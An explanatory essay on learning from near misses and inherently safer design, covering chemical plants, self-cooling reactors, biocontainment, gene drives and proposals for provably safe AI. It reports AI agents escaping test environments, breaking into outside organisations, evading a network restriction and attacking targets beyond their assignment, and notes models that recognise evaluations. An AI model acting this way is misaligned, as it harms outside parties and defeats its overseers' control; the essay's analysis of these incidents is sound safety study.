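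Their practical advice is still useful for large risks. They recommend giving critics independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Appointing a devil's advocate isn't enough, because experiments have found that this has little effect when everyone else regards the criticism as a formality.

It also helps to decide in advance how to respond to a warning. At some large technology companies, managers agree on how much downtime an online service may have. If the service exceeds that limit, engineers delay new features until it is more reliable. Managers can overrule the limit but must explain why. This works because online services fail often enough for the failures to be counted. For a technology that could cause ruin, people would have to base the limit on near misses and stop work after one, even if nobody had been hurt.

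### Could preventing small failures make a large one worse?

If people learn from small failures, preventing those failures may also prevent some learning. Wildavsky worried that too much prevention would leave society with fewer but worse surprises. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) develop a related argument against AI safety measures. They present it as a philosophical puzzle because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe.

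In one thought experiment, a rock climber is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. It would therefore be wrong to give her any. The argument about AI has the same structure.

1. AI will eventually have a serious safety failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
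2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it happens.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to improve faster than danger grows, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires far more precision than causing damage does. Even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, danger would sometimes exceed safety, and the later this happened, the worse the damage would be.

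A more serious problem is that the argument considers only the first failure. Suppose a failure this year would do $1 billion of damage, and the damage from a failure grows by 20% a year as AI becomes more powerful. Suppose also that a safety measure would cut the chance of failure each year from 50% to 25%.

| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage from the first failure | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
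| Average total damage over ten years, if development continues | $13 billion | $6.5 billion |

The measure doubles the average damage from the first failure but halves the total. The argument therefore depends on the first failure making people stop or become much more careful.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a terrorist is going to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack bigger, but it's obviously right. They reply that an early AI disaster might make later ones less likely, as an attack on the village might lead the town to improve its security. But that reply relies on people learning from disasters, and elsewhere in the paper Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people and institutions could learn from AI failures fast enough.

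The argument also applies only to safety measures that resemble the chalk. A rule that prevents anyone from climbing above four feet is like an inherently safe design, because the worst possible fall causes a broken bone. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible response to their argument. If the argument is right, it counts mainly against added protection that encourages people to build more dangerous systems.

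People can also learn about disasters without letting one happen. For much of the twentieth century, American foresters tried to put out every wildfire quickly. Dead wood built up and made some later fires much worse. Foresters now also light small fires on purpose, in places and weather that let them keep control. Developers can similarly make a system fail in a test, provided the test is safely isolated and resembles real use closely enough.

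### Practising for a first attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think no test of superintelligent AI can resemble real use closely enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can study and correct an AI only while it is too weak to take control from them. Once an AI is strong enough, a mistake in its goals could be fatal, because the AI could stop anyone from correcting it. So the developers' methods must work the first time, in conditions they could not test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

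Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, answered an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers would have to get the first critical attempt right, but thought researchers could still learn beforehand by causing failures in weaker systems, comparing ways to prevent them and improving the methods that work. OpenAI's case for gradual release also assumes that experience with one system helps people prepare for the next.

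Both sides accept that there may be a decisive first attempt, but they disagree about how much it will differ from the last rehearsal. In May 1969, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. When Apollo 11 flew two months later, only the final descent, the landing and the take-off were new.

Rehearsals for the Castle Bravo nuclear test were much less helpful. The United States had tested a thermonuclear device in 1952, but its fuel was liquid deuterium, so the test provided no evidence about how the lithium-7 in Castle Bravo's fuel would behave. Practice works when people know which differences matter, and Castle Bravo's designers didn't know that changing the fuel had made their estimate of the yield unreliable.

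Unlike a rocket, an AI system may behave differently when it can tell that people are testing it. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that the models would use the ability to hide anything. Christiano's argument is most convincing if each new system is only slightly more capable than the last. If capabilities jump, developers may have no closely comparable experience to learn from.

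### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems under test repeatedly broke into outside organisations' systems. Although these were real break-ins for the organisations affected, they were only near misses when judged against global-scale harm. They provide some early evidence of how well developers learn from warnings.

In the largest known incident, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

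At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Both companies made costly changes. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

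These steps did not prevent another incident. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-using training, testing and operation of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

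Developers did some of the things that make aviation safer. They disclosed the incidents, and OpenAI's July incident led to outside reports by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. They also stopped valuable work, even though the known damage was limited. From what is known, the September incident seems to have been much smaller than the July one, which could be due to better safeguards or just luck.

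But developers hadn't solved the underlying problem. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for an older OpenAI model. These figures don't measure the risk to the public, because the tests were simulated and the released version has filters. They do suggest that newer models can do this more often than older ones, even after developers know about the problem.

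Outsiders are beginning to examine AI companies more closely. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. On 30 September an official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks, where witnesses from the companies and people who had recently left them testified.

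To judge whether such incidents are becoming rarer, investigators would need to know how many tests the companies run, just as IATA counts flights as well as accidents. They would also need many more cases than they have now. If six incidents happened in a year and the risk never changed, the chance that at least four of them fell in the first six months would still be about one in three, and that could look like progress. Developers also replace their models every few months, which is too soon for any one of them to build up a long safety record.

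## What happened when engineers tried to design out large accidents

A design that limits the worst possible accident could give people a reason to trust a system without a long safety record. Engineers have tried to design chemical plants, nuclear reactors and living organisms this way.

### Flixborough, Bhopal and what came after

The works at Flixborough made an ingredient of nylon by blowing air through hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol. Only about 6% reacted on each pass, so about 17 tonnes had to flow through the reactors for every tonne that reacted. In March 1974 workers found a crack in one of the six reactors, removed it and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. On Saturday 1 June the pipe gave way, and tens of tonnes of cyclohexane escaped and exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, at a time when most of the staff were at home for the weekend.

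The official inquiry blamed the pipe, which the company had installed without proper design calculations. Keeping less of the dangerous material, as Kletz proposed, would have limited the explosion whatever caused the leak. If 30% of the cyclohexane had reacted on each pass, the plant would have needed to circulate only about three tonnes for every tonne that reacted.

In 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate at a plant in Bhopal. The reaction heated the tank, and most of the contents escaped as gas over the city at night. The state government attributed 3,787 deaths to the leak, and other estimates are several times higher. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the tank cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. But managers had shut down the refrigeration months earlier, workers had disconnected the flare for repairs, and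 the scrubber was too small for a leak that large.

DuPont used methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal, to make an insecticide at La Porte, Texas. It changed the process so that the plant made the chemical and used it up immediately, which removed any chance of a similar leak from a storage tank. But the insecticide unit still used methyl mercaptan, another toxic chemical, and in 2014 about 11 tonnes of it leaked and killed four workers.

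Union Carbide's sister plant in West Virginia kept storing methyl isocyanate for decades. In 2008, when Bayer owned the plant, an explosion near a tank holding several tonnes of the chemical killed two workers. A steel shield protected the tank from debris. Bayer cut its stock by about 80% the following year and later stopped making the chemical there.

### What safer plants cost, and where the risk goes

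*Preventing Toxic Terrorism* (2006), a survey by Paul Orum for the Center for American Progress, identified 284 American facilities that had reduced the danger to their neighbours, mostly by switching to safer chemicals or processes. Many were waterworks that had replaced chlorine gas with bleach or ultraviolet light. About 87% of the facilities that answered had spent less than $1 million, and roughly half had spent less than $100,000. But Orum surveyed facilities that had already changed, and those that could change cheaply were the most likely to have done so.

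Oil refineries face much higher costs. Some have units that use hydrogen fluoride, a very toxic acid, to make a component of petrol. The US Environmental Protection Agency's proposed *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) puts the cost of modifying or replacing one of these units at $50 million to $900 million.

Making a plant safer can also move risk elsewhere. Suppose a factory uses 1,000 tonnes of a toxic liquid a year, delivered in 90-tonne railway wagons. If the factory replaces its large tank with one that holds only 20 tonnes, it may have to switch to lorries carrying 18 tonnes each. The worst leak at the factory would be much smaller, but deliveries would rise from about 11 a year to 56, and the lorries might pass more homes. A waterworks that switches to bleach no longer stores chlorine gas, but another factory probably uses chlorine to make the bleach.

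People have argued about such shifts more than they have measured them. To measure one, researchers would have to follow the chemical through every factory and journey and compare accidents, which are rare at each stage.

### The American rule on safer technology

The US government has changed its mind repeatedly about whether plants must look for safer designs. The EPA introduced a requirement in 2017, rescinded it in 2019 before plants had to comply, and brought back a version in 2024, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a history of the rule by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

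The 2024 rule requires refineries and chemical manufacturers with the most heavily regulated processes to evaluate safer technologies. Some of them must also assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable and then adopt at least one safety measure. This applies to plants within a mile of a similar plant, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, and plants that have had a recent accident. Even these plants don't have to remove a hazard, because a passive protection such as a blast wall is enough, and so is an equivalent combination of alarms and procedures.

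In February 2026 the EPA proposed dropping all these requirements for existing processes and requiring only an evaluation for newly built ones. It estimates that the plants that must adopt a measure would spend about $209 million a year on the work. Accidents at those plants cost about $278 million a year on average from 2014 to 2023, so the measures would have to prevent at least 75% of that damage to pay for themselves. The EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would.

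That comparison uses a ten-year average, which would probably miss a rare disaster. Suppose these plants together have a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster. That would add $100 million to the expected yearly damage, but there would be a 98% chance of no such disaster in ten years. With that $100 million included, the rule would have to prevent about 55% of the damage. That is still a lot, though the EPA's figures also leave out some kinds of harm.

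New Jersey has long required similar reviews. In 2019 the EPA concluded that places with such programmes didn't have lower accident rates, but it later decided that New Jersey's numbers, between zero and two accidents a year in the relevant industries, were too small to support any conclusion. If the state would have had one accident a year on average without its rule, and the rule halved that, we would expect five accidents over ten years instead of ten. But there would be a 7% chance of five or fewer even if the rule had no effect.

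For hydrogen fluoride, EPA notes that six of 43 refineries caused 89% of the accident costs, and infers that most refineries manage the risk well. In 2019 a pipe ruptured at a Philadelphia refinery, and explosions threw a 17-tonne piece of a vessel across a river. More than two tonnes of hydrogen fluoride escaped. An operator drained about 150 tonnes of the acid into a separate vessel in time, but the pump for the water cannons meant to knock the gas out of the air didn't start for about 40 minutes. Nobody died. The accident is evidence that added protection can work, but also that much more acid could have escaped if it had failed.

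Critics say the proposal would do little for refineries because the United States hasn't built a new one since 1977 (Environmental Protection Network, *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs*, 2026). But the proposal would also cover new processes at existing sites. Industry groups have argued that a safety review is more useful while engineers are still designing a unit, because changing an existing one can be prohibitively expensive.

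The 2024 rule is still in force. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the EPA received about 31,000 comments on its proposed revisions and was expected to issue a final rule late in the year. On 24 September, Earthjustice, which is campaigning against the revisions, still described them as a proposal in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. Unless the EPA issues the final rule first, plants must comply with the 2024 requirements by 10 May 2027.

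### Reactors that cool themselves

After a reactor's chain reaction stops, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. This heat is about 6% of the reactor's earlier power at first, 1% after a couple of hours and 0.5% after a day. Most reactors remove it with pumps that need electricity.

On 3 April 1986, engineers in Idaho tested whether Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) would stay safe without their intervention. The small reactor sat in a pool of liquid sodium and produced 62.5 megawatts of heat. At full power, with the automatic shutdown disabled, the engineers switched off the main pumps. The sodium leaving the core heated from about 470°C to roughly 700°C, well below its boiling point of 883°C. As the core got hotter, it expanded, and more neutrons escaped instead of splitting atoms, so the chain reaction died down. Hot sodium rose and cooler sodium replaced it, which carried away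 the remaining heat.

That afternoon the engineers restarted the reactor and stopped removing heat from the pool instead. The sodium warmed slowly and the chain reaction died down again. Neither test damaged the fuel. Three weeks later, operators at Chernobyl also disabled safety systems for a test, but power in their type of reactor could surge when its cooling water boiled.

The engineers didn't test a sodium leak, a blocked coolant channel or a sudden increase in power. Sodium burns in air, and a leak caused a fire at Japan's Monju reactor in 1995. EBR-II's small core also lost neutrons more easily than a large one would, so the result may not apply to a full-sized power station.

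China's HTR-PM, a power station in Shandong province, uses a different design. Its two reactors contain uranium in graphite balls, which Nuclear News' *Chinese pebble-bed reactor passes “meltdown” test* (2024) compares in size to billiard balls. Helium flows between the balls and carries their heat to a steam generator. Engineers tested one reactor on 13 August 2023 and the other on 1 September. Each was producing 200 megawatts of heat when tested, which is below the 250 megawatts it was designed for, although IFLScience calls this full power.

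The engineers cut power to the fan that circulates the helium and to the pump that supplies water to the steam generator. The reactor then lost heat without the help of pumps or operators.

1. The balls began to heat up. Hotter uranium captures more neutrons without splitting, which slows the chain reaction. In this test the control rods also dropped in automatically and stopped it.
2. Radioactive decay kept producing heat, roughly 12 megawatts at first and 1 megawatt after a day.
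3. That heat spread from ball to ball by contact and radiation, and through the helium, until it reached the graphite around the core and then the steel vessel.
4. The vessel passed the heat to panels of water pipes on the surrounding walls. Warm water rises through pipes like these and cooler water replaces it, so the panels need no pump.
5. The hotter the core became, the faster heat flowed out, while decay produced less and less. Once more heat was leaving than decay was producing, the reactor cooled.

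New Atlas reports that conditions stabilised after about 35 hours, with no damage to the fuel. The design allows plenty of time for heat to escape. The balls in one reactor weigh about 85 tonnes, and by a rough calculation, a full day of decay heat would warm them by about 700°C if none escaped. *China Built a Nuclear Power Plant That Technically Can't Melt Down* quotes the researchers as saying that the fuel's coating holds in radioactive material up to 1,620°C.

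To achieve this, the designers had to keep the core's power density at about one-thirtieth that of an ordinary commercial reactor, so the core must be about 30 times larger to produce the same heat. The station's two reactors together generate about 210 megawatts of electricity, so matching an ordinary 1,000-megawatt station would take nine or ten such reactors.

| | EBR-II, 1986 | HTR-PM, 2023 |
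|---|---|---|
| Heat output before the test | 62.5 megawatts | 200 megawatts |
| Coolant | Liquid sodium | Helium |
| Control rods | Stayed out | Dropped in automatically |
| Coolant lost? | No | No |
| Main untested accidents | Sodium fire, blocked channel, power surge | Helium leak, water or air entering the core |

Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* describes the Chinese tests as the first at commercial scale to show that such a reactor can remove decay heat without active intervention. They were less demanding than the American tests in one respect, since the control rods worked. They also left the helium in place. Without it, less heat would leave the core and the fuel would get hotter. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, says simple calculations show natural cooling would still be enough, but the Chinese tests did not measure this.

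Such calculations were wrong for the AVR, an earlier German reactor of this type. Researchers there sent graphite balls through the core containing wires that melted at known temperatures. In a 2008 review, Rainer Moormann reported that parts of the core had been more than 200°C hotter than calculated. Water also leaked into the AVR in 1978, and steam can corrode hot graphite and speed up the chain reaction.

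GRS therefore calls the HTR-PM a reactor with inherently safe characteristics, rather than an inherently safe reactor. The reactor still contains radioactive material, but its design removes one important way for that material to escape.

### Organisms that are supposed to die

Bacteria multiply, so even a few that escape can matter. Researchers usually treat a strain as well contained if no more than 1 cell in 100 million survives without the conditions the laboratory provides. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion cells, so a strain that only just met this limit could leave 10,000 survivors (10¹² ÷ 10⁸).

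Some cells survive because DNA mutates. Suppose biologists add a gene that kills the bacterium outside the laboratory, and 1 cell in a million has a mutation that breaks the gene. Out of a trillion cells, a million would survive. If the biologists add a second killing gene that fails independently at the same rate, an average of one cell would survive. But if a single mutation can disable both genes, and 1 cell in a billion has it, about 1,000 cells would survive.

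In 2015 Daniel Mandell, George Church and colleagues tried to make escape harder by redesigning essential proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* so that it needed an amino acid that doesn't exist in nature. They found no survivors among about a trillion cells grown for two weeks without it.

By the rule of three, no survivors among a trillion cells means the true survival rate is probably below 3 in a trillion. That is thousands of times lower than the customary limit. But an industrial tank of 100,000 litres could hold 10¹⁷ cells, and at 3 in a trillion it would contain 300,000 survivors. The true number might be zero, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

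The experiment also took place in a laboratory, where the bacteria couldn't pick up useful genes from wild ones. Most laboratory strains compete badly outdoors, so a few survivors would usually die out. Mirror bacteria might persist, so scientists refused to rely on this kind of containment for them.

Researchers have tested self-limiting insects outdoors. The British company Oxitec releases male mosquitoes with a gene that kills most of their offspring before they become adults. In a trial in the Brazilian city of Juazeiro, Danilo Carvalho and colleagues (2015) measured a 78% to 95% fall in the local mosquito population, depending on how they counted. The gene disappears unless the company keeps releasing males. But a few offspring survive, and Benjamin Evans and colleagues (2019) found other DNA from the released strain in wild mosquitoes in another Brazilian city. The journal's editors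 later criticised some of the paper's claims about what this might mean.

### A gene drive that runs out

An ordinary gene passes from one parent to half of the offspring, but a gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. A gene drive could make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria, but a few escaped insects might spread it through the whole species.

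In *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (2019), Charleston Noble, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues proposed splitting a gene drive into a chain of parts, each of which needs the next in order to spread. In a three-part chain, gene A carries the useful trait, gene B makes the cell copy A, and gene C makes it copy B. Nothing makes the cell copy C, so C spreads no faster than an ordinary gene. If carriers have fewer offspring, C dies out. B then stops spreading and dies out too, followed by A.

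A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose 100 animals carry one copy of each gene in a huge population, so they nearly always mate with animals that have none. Each animal has two offspring on average, but carriers have 10% fewer. An ordinary gene reaches one of the two offspring, and a copied gene reaches both. If A, B and C stand for the number of animals carrying each gene, the numbers in the next generation are:

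- C: 0.9 × C
- B: 0.9 × (B + C)
- A: 0.9 × (A + B)

A drive that copies itself multiplies by 1.8 each generation instead.

| Generation | Carriers of C | Carriers of B | Carriers of A | Carriers of a drive that copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 35 | 380 | 1,950 | 36,000 |
| 20 | 12 | 260 | 2,570 | 13 million |
| 50 | fewer than 1 | 26 | 660 | Nearly everyone |
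| 100 | 0 | fewer than 1 | 13 | Nearly everyone |

The useful trait peaks at about 2,600 carriers and then fades, but this depends on how much the genes harm their carriers. If carriers had only 1% fewer offspring, the trait would keep spreading for about 200 generations and peak at about 270,000 carriers, and if it did no harm, it would never fade.

Sumit Dhole and colleagues found a similar problem with a more realistic model in *Invasion and migration of spatially self-limiting gene drives* (2018). They simulated two neighbouring populations that exchanged a few animals. When the trait cut carriers' fitness by up to 30%, a simple daisy-chain drive could rarely be confined to the population where people released it, even if only 0.5% of animals migrated each generation. The drive could spread a long way before it ran out.

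The chain could also become dangerous if DNA moved between its parts so that a gene began to copy itself, because the drive might then no longer run out. Noble and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the parts' DNA sequences less alike, because cells tend to swap similar sequences. They tested many such sequences in cultured cells and found that they worked.

Other researchers have tested simpler two-part drives in laboratory insects, including the mosquito that spreads dengue. These tests measured whether the copying works. The claim that a longer chain would fade away in the wild still rests on models, and researchers can't safely check it by releasing a chain that might not fade.

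### Do accidents happen whatever designers do?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying Three Mile Island, that some systems will have serious accidents however well people design and run them. He looked at two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or spare capacity to step in.

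At Three Mile Island, a pump stopped and a relief valve opened as it should, but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling. None of these problems was very serious alone. Perrow called accidents like this "normal", even if they were rare, because he thought they resulted from the nature of the system. He warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more interacting parts.

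Some inherently safer designs loosen coupling. A reactor that takes many hours to heat up is less tightly coupled than one that needs water within minutes, because people have time to understand what is happening. But storing less material can tighten coupling. If a factory makes phosgene on demand, a fault in the phosgene unit soon stops the next process, whereas a storage tank would have kept it running. Such a factory may have more interruptions but a much smaller worst possible accident.

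Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some genetic research, and tolerate and improve chemical plants and aviation. His argument comes from case studies and his own judgement about where each industry belongs. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later objected that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes the theory difficult to test. Flying has become far safer since 1984, although aircraft have become more complex.

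A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to have fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. They spent time on aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck beside fuel and bombs. They found that crews trained constantly and checked one another's work, that leaders put safety first, and that even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The group called these "high-reliability organisations".

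The researchers observed these practices but didn't measure how many accidents each one prevented. They also chose organisations with good records, and careless organisations may have some of the same practices. And carrier crews get to practise on thousands of landings.

Most of the accidents in this debate, such as Bhopal and Three Mile Island, were regional and left the rest of the world able to respond, so they provide only indirect evidence about global-scale risk. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, and the political scientist Scott Sagan used them to compare the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Because there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation or an accidental nuclear war, he expected the weapons' history to favour the high-reliability researchers.

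Scott Sagan found a long list of near misses involving US nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm there, and pilots ran to aircraft armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

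Extra safety systems sometimes created new dangers. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so its crew could check for a Soviet attack if the radar went silent. In 1968 a B-52 on this mission, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed a few miles from the base. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the base and a bomb had gone off, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same moment, just as they would in an attack.

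Sagan concluded that this history fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that military organisations often hid or reinterpreted their mistakes, which made it harder to learn from them. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed accidents were impossible, and that the two theories answered different questions. Sagan's records describe both the failures and the people who caught them, but they can't show how close any near miss came to war.

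Design did help at Thule. American engineers build warheads to be "one-point safe", meaning that if the conventional explosive goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than about 2 kilograms of TNT must be below one in a million. The explosives in all four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. Many of Sagan's other near misses began with false warnings of an attack. One-point safety would not help if a false warning led to a launch, because the weapon would still work.

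## Can AI systems be built so that they cannot cause large-scale harm?

The engineers who made nuclear warheads one-point safe could state what they had to prevent as a yield in kilograms of TNT. Nobody has an equally precise description of the harm that a general-purpose AI system must not cause. In response, some researchers want to prove that a system stays within stated limits, while others would restrict its actions, goals or knowledge.

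### Proving that a system stays within limits

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes surrounding an AI system with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against both and produces either a proof that it meets the specification or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. Under this approach, a system "cannot" cause harm in the sense that a proof rules the harm out.

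Suppose an AI system drives a cart around a warehouse.

- **World model.** The cart's sensors notice anyone who comes within 5 metres. The brakes come on half a second later and slow the cart by at least 2 metres per second every second. People can move in any direction, but no faster than 2 metres per second.
- **Specification.** The cart must never touch a person while it is moving.
- **Verifier.** At a speed of v metres per second, the cart travels 0.5v metres before the brakes come on and v²/4 metres while braking. In that time a person could walk 1 + v metres towards it. The gap closes by at most 1 + 1.5v + v²/4 metres, which equals 5 when v is 2.

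The verifier can therefore approve any cart that stays below 2 metres per second and brakes whenever it detects someone. Nobody has to understand the AI that chooses the route, because a small, separate program can check its commands and apply the brakes. The world model allows for every path people could take, rather than predicting where they will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way because an accurate model of a person would probably be too complicated for anyone to understand.

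The proof is reliable only if the description is accurate. If spilled oil halves the braking, the gap could close by 8 metres when the cart is travelling at 2 metres per second. It could also close by 8 metres if the floor is dry but someone runs at 4 metres per second. The specification may also be too narrow. A cart could meet it and still park across a fire exit or knock a shelf onto somebody.

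Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the guarantee account for uncertainty about the world model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a specification proved for n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With a one in a million chance of error each second, this lower bound is 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. They also suggest that self-driving cars use monitors that check the assumptions during the journey and hand control to a more cautious backup if an assumption fails. A car can usually pull over, but a system that runs a power grid may have no equally safe way to stop.

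A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify, since the harm depends on who follows the advice and in what circumstances. Designers can use a measurable substitute, but it may differ from what they meant. Kroll and colleagues describe an American health-care model that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.

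Some critics think the world is too complicated for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI that could carry out complicated plans against humanity would itself need an accurate model of the world, so sufficiently good models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs a model good enough for one plan to work, while a verifier must cover every plan, using a model that people can inspect. Their better reply is that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires people to write them down.

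Researchers have proved some properties of small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. The largest language models have many billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody has proved anything comparable about their effects on the world. Proofs about small networks can also fail in practice. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard fooled networks that verifiers had approved. The verifiers had assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers.

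Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that need little or no world model, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a guarantee would be useful well before anyone could verify a general-purpose AI, but it would cover only the pathogens someone had thought to list.

### Russell's restricted systems

Russell wants developers to design AI to be safe from the start rather than try to make it safe afterward. He has suggested building a "formal oracle", which would only choose which mathematically valid step to take next in solving a problem or proving a theorem. A bad choice would waste time but could never lead to a false conclusion. Russell thinks such systems would be fairly easy to prove safe and still valuable enough to offer an alternative to shutting AI down.

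Google DeepMind's AlphaProof comes close to this. It looks for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean.

That translation would be much harder outside mathematics. Nobody can prove that a drug will be safe for patients without describing the human body in mathematical terms, so a medical oracle would need the same kind of world model as guaranteed safe AI. People can also act on an oracle's answers even though the oracle itself cannot act, so a correct solution to a problem in weapons design is still dangerous.

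Russell's older proposal, for machines that do act, is to make them uncertain about what people want so that they have a reason to let people correct them. Suppose a household robot estimates that its plan is equally likely to benefit its owner by 10 points or harm her by 20.

| The robot's choice | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | −5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | 5 |

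A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good does best by asking its owner, who will stop the plan if it's bad. But a robot that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by asking, and if it expected the owner to make mistakes, it would do better to ignore her. Building in this uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept being switched off, which is weaker than making it unable to resist. Russell said in 2024 that researchers had made the method work in Minecraft but were still some way from using it to build a replacement for ChatGPT.

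Developers of any kind of system would also have to show beforehand, with high confidence, that it won't cross his "red lines". As a backup, he would consider requiring a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch that shuts the system down if it crosses a line. OpenAI's agents crossed one of these lines when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

AI companies object that nobody can make such confident claims about large language models. Russell answers that the companies chose this technology. He imagines an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers, then complained when regulators asked for proof that the birds wouldn't eat them. The comparison is fair about who bears the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that a safer kind of AI would do the same work.

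Russell would change the hardware to stop people who ignore the rules. He relies on "proof-carrying code", which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. A programmer attaches a proof that a program obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding the proof can be very difficult, but checking it is easy, and no official has to certify the program. Necula and Lee used the method to show that small programs for filtering network traffic would stay within their permitted memory.

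Proving that a program won't help somebody make a weapon is much harder. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, but the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers that nobody knows how to fully interpret. Linux, a widely used operating system, checks some small programs before running them in its most sensitive part, but security researchers have repeatedly found mistakes in the checker.

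Existing chips also run whatever software people give them. Russell proposes that approved software be designed not to run on chips that don't check proofs, so that the software and the proof-checking chips would spread together. A thief or a hostile government could remove that restriction from its own copy of the software. Because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, governments might still restrict access to them, but this would only affect systems that need those chips.

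### A predictor without goals

Russell argues that training a model to imitate people is likely to give it human goals, which it may then pursue for itself. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks who also worked on guaranteed safe AI, wants to build AI that has no goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't try to bring anything about.

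The design has two main parts. One proposes theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming that it was true or learning to imitate it.

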